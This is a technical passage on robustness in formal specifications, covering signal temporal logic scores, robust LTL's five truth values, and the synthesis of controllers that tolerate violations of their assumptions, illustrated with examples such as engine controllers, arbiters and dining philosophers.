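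| +k | 0 | true, and the system earned it | The grant exceeds the threshold by 3. |
| −k | 0 | false, and the system failed | The grant falls short by 2. |
| −∞ | −k | false whatever the system does | Impossible here, since a grant can always answer a request. |

The distinction can reveal when a test passes without checking the controller's behavior. Ferrère and colleagues examined an engine controller that must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 1% of its target for two seconds after the driver moves the accelerator pedal by more than 10 degrees. In one simulation, the controller passed with a standard score of 0.08, but the pedal had moved by only 9.95 degrees, so the rule did not apply. Output robustness was infinite and input vacuity was 0.05.

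Input vacuity and output robustness together still don't produce a degradation curve. When an assumption about the inputs fails, input vacuity can measure by how much, but output robustness is +∞ whether the system performed well or badly. Measuring the loss requires scoring the assumption and the guarantee separately, rather than as one if-then statement. For the two cars, one score would be how much harder than 8 m/s² the front car braked, and the other would be how much gap remained or how fast the cars collided. Each run then contributes one point, and the degradation curve follows the worst points.

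Output robustness holds the inputs fixed, so it also doesn't reflect what caused them. If a cleaning robot breaks its own assumption by blocking a door, the score doesn't distinguish it from a robot that found the door jammed.

### What units do to the score

A specification often combines degrees, metres and percentages, and the minimum compares them as if they shared a unit. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a robot whose position must exceed 5 and whose battery must be above 30%. At position 6 with 80% battery, the score is 1. It stays at 1 for any battery level from 31% to 100%, so it doesn't show when the battery is nearly too low. Mehdipour and colleagues rescale every signal to the range from −1 to 1. This makes the numbers comparable, but someone has to choose each signal's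 range, which determines how many metres count as much as a given share of the battery.

Ferrère and colleagues found that the choice of units can make a search for errors fail. Engineers often look for violations by changing a test's inputs step by step in whichever direction lowers the score. With the pedal angle in degrees, this procedure found a violating run of the engine controller. The researchers then expressed the angle in revolutions, so that the threshold of 10 degrees became 0.028. The rule's meaning did not change, but moments when the pedal wasn't moving now contributed a score of 0.028, smaller than anything the air-to-fuel ratio contributed. The standard score therefore stayed at 0.028 for all 100 attempts, and the search found no violation. A search guided by output robustness found one after 88 attempts.

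In the other case study, a hydrogen fuel-cell system with almost 4,000 model blocks, an on/off input had the same effect. The standard score was 0.5 for every run that passed and −0.5 for every run that failed. Output robustness varied with the quality of the response, but searches guided by either score found no violation.

### One bad instant

The score for "always" is the smallest margin at any instant, so a single instant can determine the score of a whole run. Mehdipour and colleagues compare two signals that must stay above 0.5 at five successive moments. The first clears the threshold by 0.5 at four of the moments and by 0.1 at the other. The second clears it by 0.1 at all five. Under the standard measure, both signals score 0.1.

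Their alternative score averages over all moments. If a run satisfies "always", with scores r₁ to r_N at the individual moments, the averaged score is a geometric mean:

((1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_N))^(1/N) − 1.

This gives 0.41 for the first signal and 0.1 for the second. If a signal violates the rule at any moment, the score is the sum of the negative scores divided by N. A run that violates a rule by 0.5 at one reading in a hundred scores −0.005, while a run that violates it by 0.5 at all hundred readings scores −0.5. The standard score is −0.5 for both runs.

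Averaging accounts for duration, and the score's sign still correctly indicates whether the run satisfies the specification. But a perturbation smaller than the score can now make the run fail. Mehdipour and colleagues write that a satisfied specification stays satisfied under perturbations up to the size of their score. Their own example contradicts this, since a dip of 0.2 at the weak moment makes the first signal fail, despite its score of 0.41. For the design rule, the minimum is the right choice. The average is more useful for comparing controllers that all pass, or for seeing whether a failing one is improving.

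An average also combines the magnitude and duration of violations into one number, so the two can't be separated afterward. A single violation of 0.5 adds as much to the total as fifty violations of 0.01. Tabuada and Neider's five-valued logic instead grades violations by how they recur and ignores their magnitude.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the minimum-and-maximum score as the most commonly used in testing and monitoring. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several alternatives for planning a vehicle's movements and adds one that combines space and time.

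### When the estimate is too cautious

The recursive score never exceeds the true distance to a change of verdict, but it can be much smaller. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by 2 before breaking the rule. But the recursive score is the larger of the distances from the signal to the nearest edge of each range. Both distances are 1, so the score is 1.

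The gap between a run's score and its actual distance from violation can even be infinite. Every number is at least 0 or at most 0, so no signal can violate "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)". Yet a signal that stays at 0 gets a score of 0, which doesn't show whether it satisfies the specification.

The errors come from "or" and "eventually", where a disturbance must make several alternatives fail at once but the score is based only on the best one. If a formula contains only basic statements joined by "and" and "always", as the first fridge rule does, the score of a satisfying run equals the true distance. For the design rule, the error is safe, because an engineer who relies on the estimate may add more margin than necessary but never too little.

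### From one run to a whole system

A thousand simulated runs with good scores do not guarantee that the next one will pass, because it may start from conditions that nobody simulated. The design rule can close this gap if starting points within a certain distance of each other always lead to runs within δ of each other. One simulation with a score above δ then shows that every start within that distance of its own will also pass, and a finite number of simulations may cover all possible starts. Fainekos and Pappas cite earlier work that verified linear systems over a bounded time in this way.

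Planning software can also maximise the score to find the run with the largest margin. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026), the score counts robots. A plan with a score of 1 has one more robot than its tasks require, even at the tightest point. The usual method translates the problem into linear constraints with many yes-or-no variables, and slows down quickly as plans get longer. Smith and Leahy instead use a solver that handles logical structure directly. It was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP, an open-source program for the usual method, but slower than the commercial program Gurobi. Such a planner maximises the margin in its model, which protects the real robots only as far as they behave like the modelled ones.

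Monitoring doesn't need a model because it scores the actual run as it happens. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library does this for robots and other machines. For the rule that a signal must always stay below 1.1, it computes a score of +0.048 for one controller and −0.198 for another. If a rule is about the future, the monitor has to wait before it can give a final score. For example, if the fridge reaches 7 °C at noon, the monitor can't give the final score for the second rule until 2 p.m. The library therefore rewrites rules with a time limit as equivalent rules about the past and evaluates them once the limit has expired.

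Two other works from 2026 extend the score to rules without a fixed numerical threshold. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) covers rules such as "the signal settles near some level", which leave the level unspecified. The score is based on the level and stretch of time that fit the signal best. In one example, the signal goes 0.125 outside the permitted band even in the best stretch. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the rules for "and", "always" and "eventually" to learned representations of what a machine perceives. The score of a basic statement measures how close the current representation is to a reference. That distance is not in metres or degrees, so an engineer applying the design rule would have to know how far fog or a dirty lens can move the representation.

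## Can a logic demand that small violations cause only small losses?

In linear temporal logic (LTL), the requirement "if the power is always on, then the site is always reachable" allows a website to stay down for ever after one brief power cut. Tabuada and Neider designed robust LTL, or rLTL, to prevent this. In rLTL, the site may go down only temporarily if the power cuts are temporary, and if the cuts keep recurring, it may keep going down but must keep coming back. rLTL changes what the formulas mean, but they look the same as in LTL apart from a dot on each temporal operator, and the designer doesn't have to supply any numbers.

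### Five degrees of "always"

In rLTL, "the power is always on" has one of five values, written as four digits. Each digit is 1 if a particular condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The conditions, in order, are that the power is on at every step, from some step onward, infinitely often, and at least once. Each condition implies all the later ones, so only five combinations can occur.

| Value of "always p" | When p holds | Power supply |
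|---|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step | There is never a power cut. |
| 0111 | at all but finitely many steps | After a few cuts, the power stays on for good. |
| 0011 | infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | Cuts keep recurring, and the power keeps coming back. |
| 0001 | at least once, but only finitely often | The power works for a while, then goes off for good. |
| 0000 | never | The site never has power. |

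Only 1111 counts as true. The other four values are degrees of falsehood, from the mildest to the worst.

Whether "always p" holds depends on how many steps satisfy p and how many don't, but not on their order. Each count can be zero, positive but finite, or infinite. A run has infinitely many steps, so at least one count must be infinite, which leaves five combinations, one for each truth value. Tabuada and Neider did not divide "finite" further, into one failure, two failures and so on, because they wanted to stay within what LTL can express with "always" and "eventually". A formula built from these two operators has the same truth value whether a step occurs once or a million times in a row.

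The values of longer formulas follow from the values of their parts.

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| basic statement p | 1111 if p holds at the current step, otherwise 0000 |
| φ and ψ | the lower of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the higher of the two values |
| not φ | 0000 if φ has the value 1111, otherwise 1111 |
| eventually φ | the highest value φ has at any step from now on |
| always φ | first digit: φ's first digit is 1 at every step; second: φ's second digit is 1 from some step on; third: φ's third digit is 1 infinitely often; fourth: φ's fourth digit is 1 at least once |
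| if φ, then ψ | 1111 if φ's value is no higher than ψ's, otherwise ψ's value |

"Eventually p" fails only if p never happens, so for a basic statement p the formula's value is always 1111 or 0000. Under negation, every value below 1111 counts as false, so negating any of them gives 1111, or fully true. Some classical laws therefore no longer hold. A contradiction still can't reach 1111, but it can rise above the lowest value, 0000. For example, if the power fails once, "always on" has the value 0111 and "not always on" has the value 1111, so their conjunction has the value 0111.

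### What the site owes after a power cut

The logic's central rule is the one for "if", which makes a conditional guarantee fully true exactly when its conclusion is at least as true as its assumption. This gives five cases for "if the power is always on, then the site is always reachable".

| Value of the assumption | What full truth requires of the site |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It is always reachable. |
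| 0111 | It is reachable from some point on, without interruption. |
| 0011 | It is reachable again and again. |
| 0001 | It is reachable at least once. |
| 0000 | Nothing. |

The first row is the ordinary LTL specification, and the next three are what rLTL adds. An engineer could get the same effect in LTL by writing out four separate conditionals:

- if always p, then always q;
- if eventually always p, then eventually always q;
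- if always eventually p, then always eventually q;
- if eventually p, then eventually q.

Every rLTL formula translates into four LTL formulas, one per digit, and every LTL formula has an rLTL counterpart, so the two logics have the same expressive power. The advantage of rLTL is that the weaker requirements follow automatically from the original one.

Adding dots to an existing specification can make it stricter. Tabuada and Neider wrote in 2015 that the first digit of a formula's value is its truth value in LTL. In *Being correct is not enough* (2021), they showed with Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues that this fails for conditionals. Suppose the power is off at the first step and on ever after, but the site never works. The LTL formula is true, because its assumption that the power is always on is false. The rLTL formula scores 0000, because the assumption scores 0111 and the guarantee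 0000. To recover the LTL meaning, one has to replace "if φ, then ψ" with "not φ, or ψ" before adding the dots.

The gain is smaller for GR(1) specifications, in which every assumption and guarantee has the form "always eventually". Such a statement can score only 1111, 0001 or 0000, because "infinitely often, from some point on" means the same as "infinitely often". If every door in the cleaning robot's building opens at least once and one then jams shut, the robot has to visit each room only once. The robot can also still escape its obligations by blocking a door from the start so that it never opens, because the assumption then scores 0000 and the specification requires nothing of the robot.

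### Reading a value below 1111

If a conditional scores less than 1111, it has the same score as its guarantee, and its assumption scored higher. For example, if the conditional about the website scores 0011, the site kept going down and coming back, even though the power was off only finitely often or not at all.

The score also gives a usable promise when an engineer has proved it for every run of a system. The definition of "if" ensures that

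value of the guarantee ≥ the lower of (value of the assumption, value of the conditional).

If every run scores at least 0011, the site will be reachable infinitely often in any run where the power is on infinitely often. This guarantee is weaker than the one the engineer hoped for.

A score of 1111 is less informative about the run itself, because it may mean that everything worked or that power and site failed equally badly. A worse environment can even raise the score. If the site's outages recur for ever after a single power cut, the conditional scores 0011, but if the power cuts also recur for ever, it scores 1111. To find out what happened, one still has to look at the values for power and site separately, as with the scores for real-valued signals.

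Anevlavis and colleagues tried the logic on a published model of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The specification assumes that electrical power, pumps and hydraulic supply are always normal, and requires that a rolling wheel never brakes unless the left pedal is pressed. They added a fault that made the pedal's sensor repeatedly miss presses, and let the assumption fail finitely many times. The LTL check returned "true", although both the assumption and the guarantee were false. The rLTL check returned 0011, because the guarantee kept failing even though the supplies had recovered for good. The temporary disturbance therefore did not justify the continuing failures.

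They also checked 160 specifications from a verification contest. Of these, 86 were fully true, 22 scored 0111, 41 scored 0011, 7 scored 0001 and 4 scored 0000. An ordinary check would have returned "false" for the other 74. The four that scored 0000 were formulas that can only score 0000 or 1111, so every failed specification that could hold in a weaker form did. A designer who sees 0111 might look for a fault that occurs while the system starts up or recovers, and one who sees 0011 might look for a fault that keeps coming back.

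### What the extra values cost

To verify a system, an algorithm usually turns the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that checks whether a run satisfies the formula. For LTL, the number of states grows roughly as 2ᵏ, where k is the number of distinct subformulas. Tabuada and Neider construct an automaton for rLTL that grows as 5ᵏ, because each subformula has five possible values instead of two. "If always p, then always q" has five subformulas (p, q, "always p", "always q" and the whole), so, ignoring smaller factors, the bound rises from 32 states to 3,125. Translating the formula into LTL first can give an even larger bound. Anevlavis and colleagues calculate a bound of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, for checking just the second digit of the formula's value that way.

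As with LTL, verification takes time exponential in the number of subformulas and polynomial in the size of the system, while synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the number of subformulas. The synthesis algorithm assumes a hostile environment, so its controllers may miss chances to do better in a less hostile one. Adaptive strategies, such as those in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022), address this problem.

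For many practical formulas, the price is lower. Anevlavis and colleagues allow one conditional at the outermost level, but no "always" in the "if" part of any conditional inside it. (The same restriction applies to "release", a relative of "always".) More than 95% of the formulas in a public collection meet these conditions. The algorithm then checks the digits separately, starting with the weakest requirement, "at least once", and stops at the first one that fails. It needs at most four checks, each with an automaton of about

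2ᵏ⁻ᵐ · 3ᵐ

states, where m is the number of subformulas that begin with "always" or "release". In the website example, k is 5 and m is 2, which gives 72 states.

In 24 experiments on a model of an air traffic control system, rLTL verification took 66 seconds on average, about two and a half times as long as the 26 seconds for LTL verification. The longest runs took about 12 minutes for rLTL and 5 minutes for LTL. Nobody had proved that the 5ᵏ bound is the best possible in general.

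### Choices, deadlines and several agents

Some guarantees concern what a system *could* do, which no formula about single runs can express. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extends the five values to branching-time logics, which describe all the possible futures from each state. In the paper's example, office workers should never visit a robot's dock, and the robot must always be able to return to it in one step. If the workers visit only finitely often in every future, the robot must eventually regain this ability for good in every future.

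A specification's score can depend on where the words "in every future" appear. Suppose there are two possible futures. In the first, the workers never come near the dock, but the robot loses its way back after the first step. In the second, the workers occupy the dock from the second step on. The specification "if the workers behave in every future, then the robot can return in every future" is fully true, because the workers' behaviour in the second future lowers the value of the assumption for both, which excuses the robot's failure in the first. If the specification is instead "in every future, if the workers behave, then the robot can return", the logic evaluates each future separately and the score drops to 0001.

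Nayak and colleagues showed that verification and synthesis for these robust logics stay in the same complexity classes as for the ordinary ones, and they describe the robustness as "free". The term refers to how computing time grows, so the robust versions may still be slower by a constant factor.

Prompt-LTL extends LTL so that a single bound, not fixed in advance, can limit how long every "eventually" may take. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) combines it with rLTL without raising the complexity class. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) applies rLTL's five truth values to what groups of agents can achieve through their strategies.

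Tabuada and Neider also sketch a mirror image of rLTL, with four degrees of truth instead of four degrees of falsehood. If a specification requires only that the site is eventually reachable if the power is eventually on, this logic would give a higher degree of truth to a site that is always reachable when the power is always on. They leave open how to combine the two logics.

### Is a million-step outage a small violation?

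The ordering of rLTL's five values can conflict with common sense. Suppose one website is down for its first million seconds, about eleven and a half days, and then works perfectly forever. Another is down for one second in every thousand, forever. The first scores 0111 and the second 0011, so rLTL ranks the first higher. But the second site would take almost 32 years to accumulate as much downtime as the first. An owner who plans to replace the site in five years would be better off with the second.

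No finite observation can distinguish the two values either, because a site that has dropped out every thousand seconds for ten years may never drop out again.

Conditionals are insensitive to numbers in the same way. A one-second power cut lowers the assumption's value to 0111, and a site that then stays down for a million seconds still fully satisfies the specification if it eventually recovers. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* describes the permitted violation of the guarantee as proportional to the violation of the assumption. This is true only in the sense that the guarantee may fall no further down the five-step scale than the assumption. The guarantee is brittle when measured in seconds of downtime, because the permitted loss is finite but has no upper limit, however short the power cut.

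rLTL is better suited to services that can resume after a failure than to preventing irreversible harm. Suppose the front car in the safe-distance example brakes too hard once, and the rear car hits it once before the cars separate. "The front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s²" and "the rear car never hits the front car" then both score 0111, so the conditional is fully true even though the cars collided.

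Tabuada and Neider accepted these limits in exchange for a logic that works with any LTL specification without changes. A designer would have to add information to the specification to say how much worse two outages are than one.

### Two broken assumptions count as one

Suppose the website depends on both power and a network connection. The assumption "power always on and network always on" scores 0111 whether only the power fails briefly or both do, because "and" takes the lower of the two values. rLTL therefore cannot require a better response to one broken assumption than to two.

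Tabuada and Neider deliberately gave a conjunction the lower of its two parts' values. Any other standard rule for "and" would sometimes give it a lower value than either part. But if power and network each fail at only finitely many steps, then at least one of them is down at only finitely many steps, so the conjunction has also failed in the mildest way and 0111 is the correct value.

This argument doesn't apply to failures that recur forever. Suppose the power is off at every even step and the network is off at every odd step. "Always power on" and "always network on" each score 0011, so joining them with "and" also gives 0011. But the two are never on together, so "always (power on and network on)" scores 0000. The two formulas are equivalent in LTL, but in rLTL the first assumption requires the site to be reachable infinitely often, while the second requires nothing. What the site must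 guarantee can therefore depend on how an engineer writes the assumption.

Under other rules for "and", the result does depend on the number of failures. If truth values are numbers between 0 and 1, one can multiply them, so that two statements with the value 0.9 give 0.81 and three give 0.73. Someone then has to justify giving a brief power cut 0.9 rather than 0.99. Other researchers compare the number of violated assumptions with the number of violated guarantees, or limit the ratio between the system's errors and the environment's. To limit the ratio, the designer must supply functions that specify what counts as an error and how much it counts.

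Anevlavis and colleagues also review an approach that subtracts the number of steps at which the assumption fails from the number at which the guarantee fails, then divides by the number of steps in the run. If the power never fails, this average is the share of time the site is down. In the long run, the average is 0 for the site with the million-second outage and 0.001 for the one with recurring dropouts. This agrees with rLTL's ranking, but the average no longer distinguishes the first site from one that never failed.

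Discounting gives early failures more weight than later ones. If permanent failure counts as a loss of 1, a discount rate of one millionth per second gives a loss of 0.63 for the long outage and 0.001 for the recurring dropouts, which reverses the ranking. At one ten-billionth per second, the losses are 0.0001 and 0.001, so the long outage is again the smaller violation. The designer has to choose the rate, and Anevlavis and colleagues point out that it is not always clear which measure will produce the desired behaviour.

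## How can a controller be built to tolerate violations?

A synthesis algorithm solves a game on a finite graph whose states are all the possible situations. The controller and the environment move a token along the graph's edges forever. At some states the environment chooses the next move, for example by sending a request, and at the others the controller does. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, and a strategy that wins against every environment can serve directly as the controller's program.

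Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues report in *Specification-Centered Robustness* that synthesis tools have produced several controllers with a "sulk state", which they enter when the environment first violates an assumption and never leave. Ehlers notes in *Generalized Rabin(1) Synthesis with Applications to Robust System Synthesis* that controllers designed by hand typically handle violations better. Engineers who want a tolerant controller from a synthesis tool therefore have to change the game the tool solves, so that moves after a violation still affect the outcome.

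### A price for every error

In 2009, Bloem, Greimel, Henzinger and Jobstmann proposed counting the errors made by both the environment and the controller. They explain the idea with an arbiter for two clients, much like the controller described earlier that may never grant two requests at once. Here, the arbiter must grant each request in the next time step. Each time both clients make a request at once, the environment's error count rises by 1. Each missed grant or double grant adds 1 to the arbiter's count. Counting continues after an error, so later errors are included too.

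A controller is k-robust if there is a constant d such that, in every finite opening stretch of every run,

system errors ≤ k · environment errors + d.

The constant d permits a few errors even if the environment behaves perfectly, so designers separately require that the controller make none when the environment makes none. Over a long run, d hardly affects the average error rate, so the controller's error rate is at most proportional to the environment's. For example, if the clients make simultaneous requests at one step in a million, a 2-robust arbiter makes on average at most two errors per million steps.

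Bloem and colleagues compare three arbiters that all meet the original specification. In the first, a single simultaneous request can lead to errors forever, so it is not k-robust for any k. The second is 2-robust. If both clients ask at every step, it alternates between granting client 2 and granting nobody, so one simultaneous request can leave both clients without a grant. The third always grants one of the two clients and is 1-robust. No arbiter can do better, because an isolated simultaneous request forces it either to deny one client or to grant both at once.

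The value of k describes only the worst case, and it also depends on how the designer counts errors. If client 1 asks at two successive steps and gets nothing, that can naturally be counted as one error or two.

### Recovery after the last error

A simpler requirement, without k, is only that finitely many environment errors must never cause infinitely many system errors. The formula itself would permit a million system errors after a single environment error.

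A finite-state controller that meets the requirement can make only a limited number of errors between two environment errors. If it made more errors than there are combined states of the controller and the error counter, it would make two of them in the same combined state. The environment could then make it repeat the stretch between those two errors forever without committing another error itself, which the requirement forbids. Every such controller is therefore k-robust for some k, although k may be very large. The time needed to synthesise one grows with the square of the number of states in the specification. The known bound on the time needed to find the smallest possible k grows with at least the fifth power.

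Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, added the requirement to RATSY, a tool that synthesises controllers from GR(1) specifications. The usual game graph contains no moves that break a safety property. The robust version adds such moves and marks each one as an environment error or a system error. The controller must then satisfy two conditions:

- if system errors occur infinitely often, so do environment errors;
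- if every liveness assumption holds infinitely often, so does every liveness guarantee.

A condition of the form "if *a* happens infinitely often, so does *b*" is a Streett pair, and RATSY solves a game with two of them. To fit many assumptions into one pair, it uses a counter that stays at *i* until assumption *i* holds, then moves on, and returns to 0 after the last one. The counter reaches 0 infinitely often if and only if every assumption holds infinitely often. Another counter does the same for the guarantees.

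In the two-client example, the robust arbiter grants one of two simultaneous requests and carries on. Bloem and colleagues measured how this robustness affects the arbiter's size for larger numbers of clients, counting lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

| Clients | Time, ordinary | Time, robust | Lines, ordinary | Lines, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s | 85 | 501 |
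| 5 | 0.18 s | 11 s | 324 | 5,614 |
| 10 | 0.81 s | 58 min | 1,072 | 90,215 |
| 15 | 3.3 s | 7.3 h | 2,215 | 6.2 million |

With 15 clients, the robust version took almost 8,000 times as long to build and was 2,800 times as large. In simulations, the robust arbiters behaved much better than required. After an environment error, they usually made at most one error before recovering.

### Surviving a number of disturbances

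Most specifications also assume that the controller's actions have their intended effect, but a wheel can slip or a valve can stick. If the game lets the environment decide when actions fail, a hostile environment will make every action fail, and the controller usually can't win.

*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) instead treats such disturbances as rare events. Building on work by Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, it adds "disturbance edges" to the graph. When the controller moves, the token may follow one of these edges instead of the intended one. The model includes no assumption about how often this happens.

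A strategy is α-resilient from a state if it wins every run from that state with *fewer than* α disturbances. A 1-resilient strategy is therefore an ordinary winning strategy, which need not survive any disturbance, and a 3-resilient strategy survives up to two. Two further values, ω and ω+1, rank above every whole number. An ω-resilient strategy survives any finite number of disturbances, and an (ω+1)-resilient strategy survives even infinitely many. The resilience of a state is the highest value that any strategy achieves from it.

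In an example from Neider and colleagues, Alice's father repeatedly asks her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so this strategy is (ω+1)-resilient. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry with her, which must not happen infinitely often, so the strategy is ω-resilient. If she sends her younger brother, he may drop the jug, which must not happen even once, so the strategy is only 1-resilient.

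To compute the resilience of every state, the algorithm gives the value 0 to all states from which the controller cannot win even without disturbances. It then alternates between two rules:

- **Disturbance:** If a disturbance can lead from a state to one with value r, the state's value is at most r + 1.
- **Risk:** If the environment can force the run into a state with value r, or if the controller can avoid such states only by failing at its task, the state's value is at most r.

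For example, a robot patrols an icy pier with three lanes. Lane 1 runs along the edge, and each slip carries the robot one lane closer to the water. The water has value 0, so the disturbance rule gives lane 1 the value 1, lane 2 the value 2 and lane 3 the value 3. If the robot must also keep returning to a charger in lane 1, it cannot avoid the edge without failing at its task, so the risk rule gives all three lanes the value 1. The robot may still spend most of its time in lane 3, but no strategy can guarantee that it survives even one slip.

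The finite values are always smaller than the number of states, so in a game with 50 states, a controller that can survive 49 disturbances can survive any finite number. The number of times the algorithm calls an ordinary game solver is proportional to the number of states, so the overhead is only polynomial. Optimally resilient strategies also need no more memory than ordinary winning strategies.

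### Bursts with time to recover

Without the charger, a robot that slips from lane 3 to lane 1 can survive two more slips once it returns to lane 3, which is more useful than a limit of two slips over its whole lifetime. Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, call a system k-resilient if it can recover from up to k faults, infinitely many times, provided that a short period without faults separates each block of faults from the next. The pier robot is 2-resilient by this definition, while Neider and colleagues' definition gives lane 3 the value 3.

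Ehlers and Topcu (2014) adapted the idea to GR(1) specifications, as Bloem and colleagues describe in their survey of assumptions. The controller must fulfil its guarantees as long as at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. This is a threshold guarantee, with k as the threshold. Ehlers and Topcu modify the specification so that an ordinary GR(1) algorithm can solve the problem.

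The method also distinguishes between assumptions. A controller might be able to tolerate the failure of either of two sensors, depending on which strategy it uses, but not the failure of both. The method then lists every combination of tolerated violations to which no other violation can be added, and the designer chooses one.

The number of violations a controller can tolerate can reveal a mistake in the specification. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* gives the example of a delivery robot on a grid. The robot must eventually visit a target region whenever it receives a signal to move, and it must never hit an obstacle. The specification assumes that the robot moves in the direction it chooses, and that the signal comes only after the robot has declared itself ready. Ehlers and Raman expected the robot to tolerate one wrong movement, because the target lies one cell from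 the obstacle, but the analysis found that it could tolerate five. The specification did not require the robot to keep declaring itself ready, so the robot could avoid ever having to go near the obstacle. Adding that requirement reduced the number to one.

### The philosopher who never stops eating

Violations of liveness assumptions can't be counted step by step, so *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) counts how many assumptions fail and how many guarantees fail with them.

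Their example is a variant of a classic puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two chopsticks to eat, so neighbours can't eat at the same time. A scheduler sees who is hungry and decides who eats. For each philosopher, it must give three guarantees:

- while she eats, her neighbours do not;
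- once she has started, she eats until she is no longer hungry;
- if she is hungry, she eventually eats.

The specification assumes that every philosopher who is eating eventually loses her appetite. It has five assumptions of this kind and fifteen guarantees. All three schedulers in the table meet the specification. The last two columns show what happens if philosopher 1 starts eating and stays hungry forever.

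| Scheduler | Who eats | Outcome | Broken guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | One philosopher at a time, in turn | 1 eats forever, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 starve. | 4 |
| D2 | Fixed pairs (1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5), each of which eats until both are full | 1 and 3 eat forever, and 2, 4 and 5 starve. | 3 |
| D3 | Two at a time, and as soon as one is full, another with free chopsticks starts | 1 eats forever, 3 and 4 take turns, and 2 and 5 starve. | 2 |

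When Bloem and colleagues gave the specification to RATSY, the resulting scheduler also let philosophers 1 and 3 eat forever while the other three starved.

No scheduler can get below two. Once philosopher 1 is eating, the scheduler may not interrupt her, and both her neighbours need a chopstick that she is holding. It can't take the chopsticks away even in an emergency, because at any moment she may still be about to finish. It also can't avoid the problem by never serving her. If she never eats, she never breaks the assumption about eating philosophers, so the scheduler would violate its specification while that assumption still holds.

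### Turning the count into a formula

D3 satisfies an additional requirement that D1 and D2 do not. If at least four of the five assumptions hold, then at least three of the five hungry-philosopher guarantees hold, as do all the safety guarantees. The general form is

(some k assumptions all hold) implies (some l guarantees all hold).

GR(1) synthesis cannot handle "some k" directly, because it expects a fixed list of conditions joined by "and". But "at least two of three guarantees hold" is equivalent to "in every pair of guarantees, at least one holds". And "GF g₁ or GF g₂" means the same as "GF (g₁ or g₂)", because if one or the other happens infinitely often, at least one of them must do so by itself. The requirement therefore becomes

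GF (g₁ or g₂) and GF (g₁ or g₃) and GF (g₂ or g₃),

which has the right form. The list can get very long. "At least three of five" needs 10 conditions, and "at least ten of twenty" needs 167,960. Bloem and colleagues proved that solving games with the original, compact requirements is coNP-complete, so there is probably no way around this growth.

A single pair of numbers may not be enough to tell two schedulers apart. With seven philosophers, a scheduler that lets two eat at once and one that lets three eat at once can both limit the damage from one insatiable philosopher to two broken guarantees. If two philosophers never stop eating, the first scheduler may leave the other five to starve, while the second still feeds one of them and leaves four. A designer can distinguish them by adding a requirement for the case of two failed assumptions. (The formula that Bloem and colleagues print for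 this case allows only three broken guarantees, so the better scheduler would fail it too.)

Each pair (k, l) adds one GR(1) formula. For r such formulas, the synthesis time is at most proportional to

|Q|ʳ · |δ| · (mn)^(r(r+1)) · r!,

where |Q| is the number of states in the specification, |δ| the number of transitions, m the number of assumptions and n the number of guarantees. For r = 1, this is |Q| · |δ| · (mn)², which beats the earlier bound of |Q|² · |δ| · mn when there are many more states than conditions. The resulting controller can have up to |Q| · ((m+1)(n+1))ʳ · r! states. With five assumptions, five guarantees and r = 2, that is 2,592 times the size of the specification. An older algorithm by Zielonka takes longer but would need only 50 times.

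The designer also has to rank the possible requirements, because counting failures alone does not determine which controller is better. One controller may meet every guarantee when one assumption fails and none when two fail, while another falls slightly short in both cases. The algorithm then starts with the most demanding requirement and works down until it finds one that a controller can meet. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) later combined this approach with recovery from temporary violations of safety assumptions.

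### Comparing outputs with and without a disturbance

All these methods evaluate a controller against its specification. Another approach, borrowed from control theory, measures how far a disturbance moves the system's output from what it would otherwise have been.

Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh (2008) applied gain to systems with finitely many input and output symbols. A gain bound limits the total effect on the output to a multiple of the total disturbance, plus a constant, much as k-robustness limits errors. Tabuada and several co-authors added a requirement about time. In *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2013) require that bounded disturbances have bounded effects and that the effects of a sporadic disturbance eventually disappear. For example, if a disturbance of size 3 may shift the output by at most 6, and this limit shrinks by 1 at every step,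 the effect is gone after six steps.

Two small circuits in *Lipschitz Robustness of Timed I/O Systems* (2015) show why the second requirement matters. In both, the output is on if the input or a stored bit is on. A brief input error affects the output forever in one circuit, but only for a limited time in the other. A circuit of this kind behaves the first way if it stores its previous output, because one false pulse then keeps it on. If it stores the previous input instead, the pulse affects the output for only one more step.

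This approach needs no list of assumptions or penalties for breaking them, but it does need a way to measure the distance between outputs. It can also conflict with the specification. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system whose output must always match its first input, whether on or off. Changing that input must change every later output, so no correct system can make the effect fade. Conversely, an arbiter that never grants anything meets every requirement of this kind, because disturbances can't change its output.

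### When no tolerant controller exists

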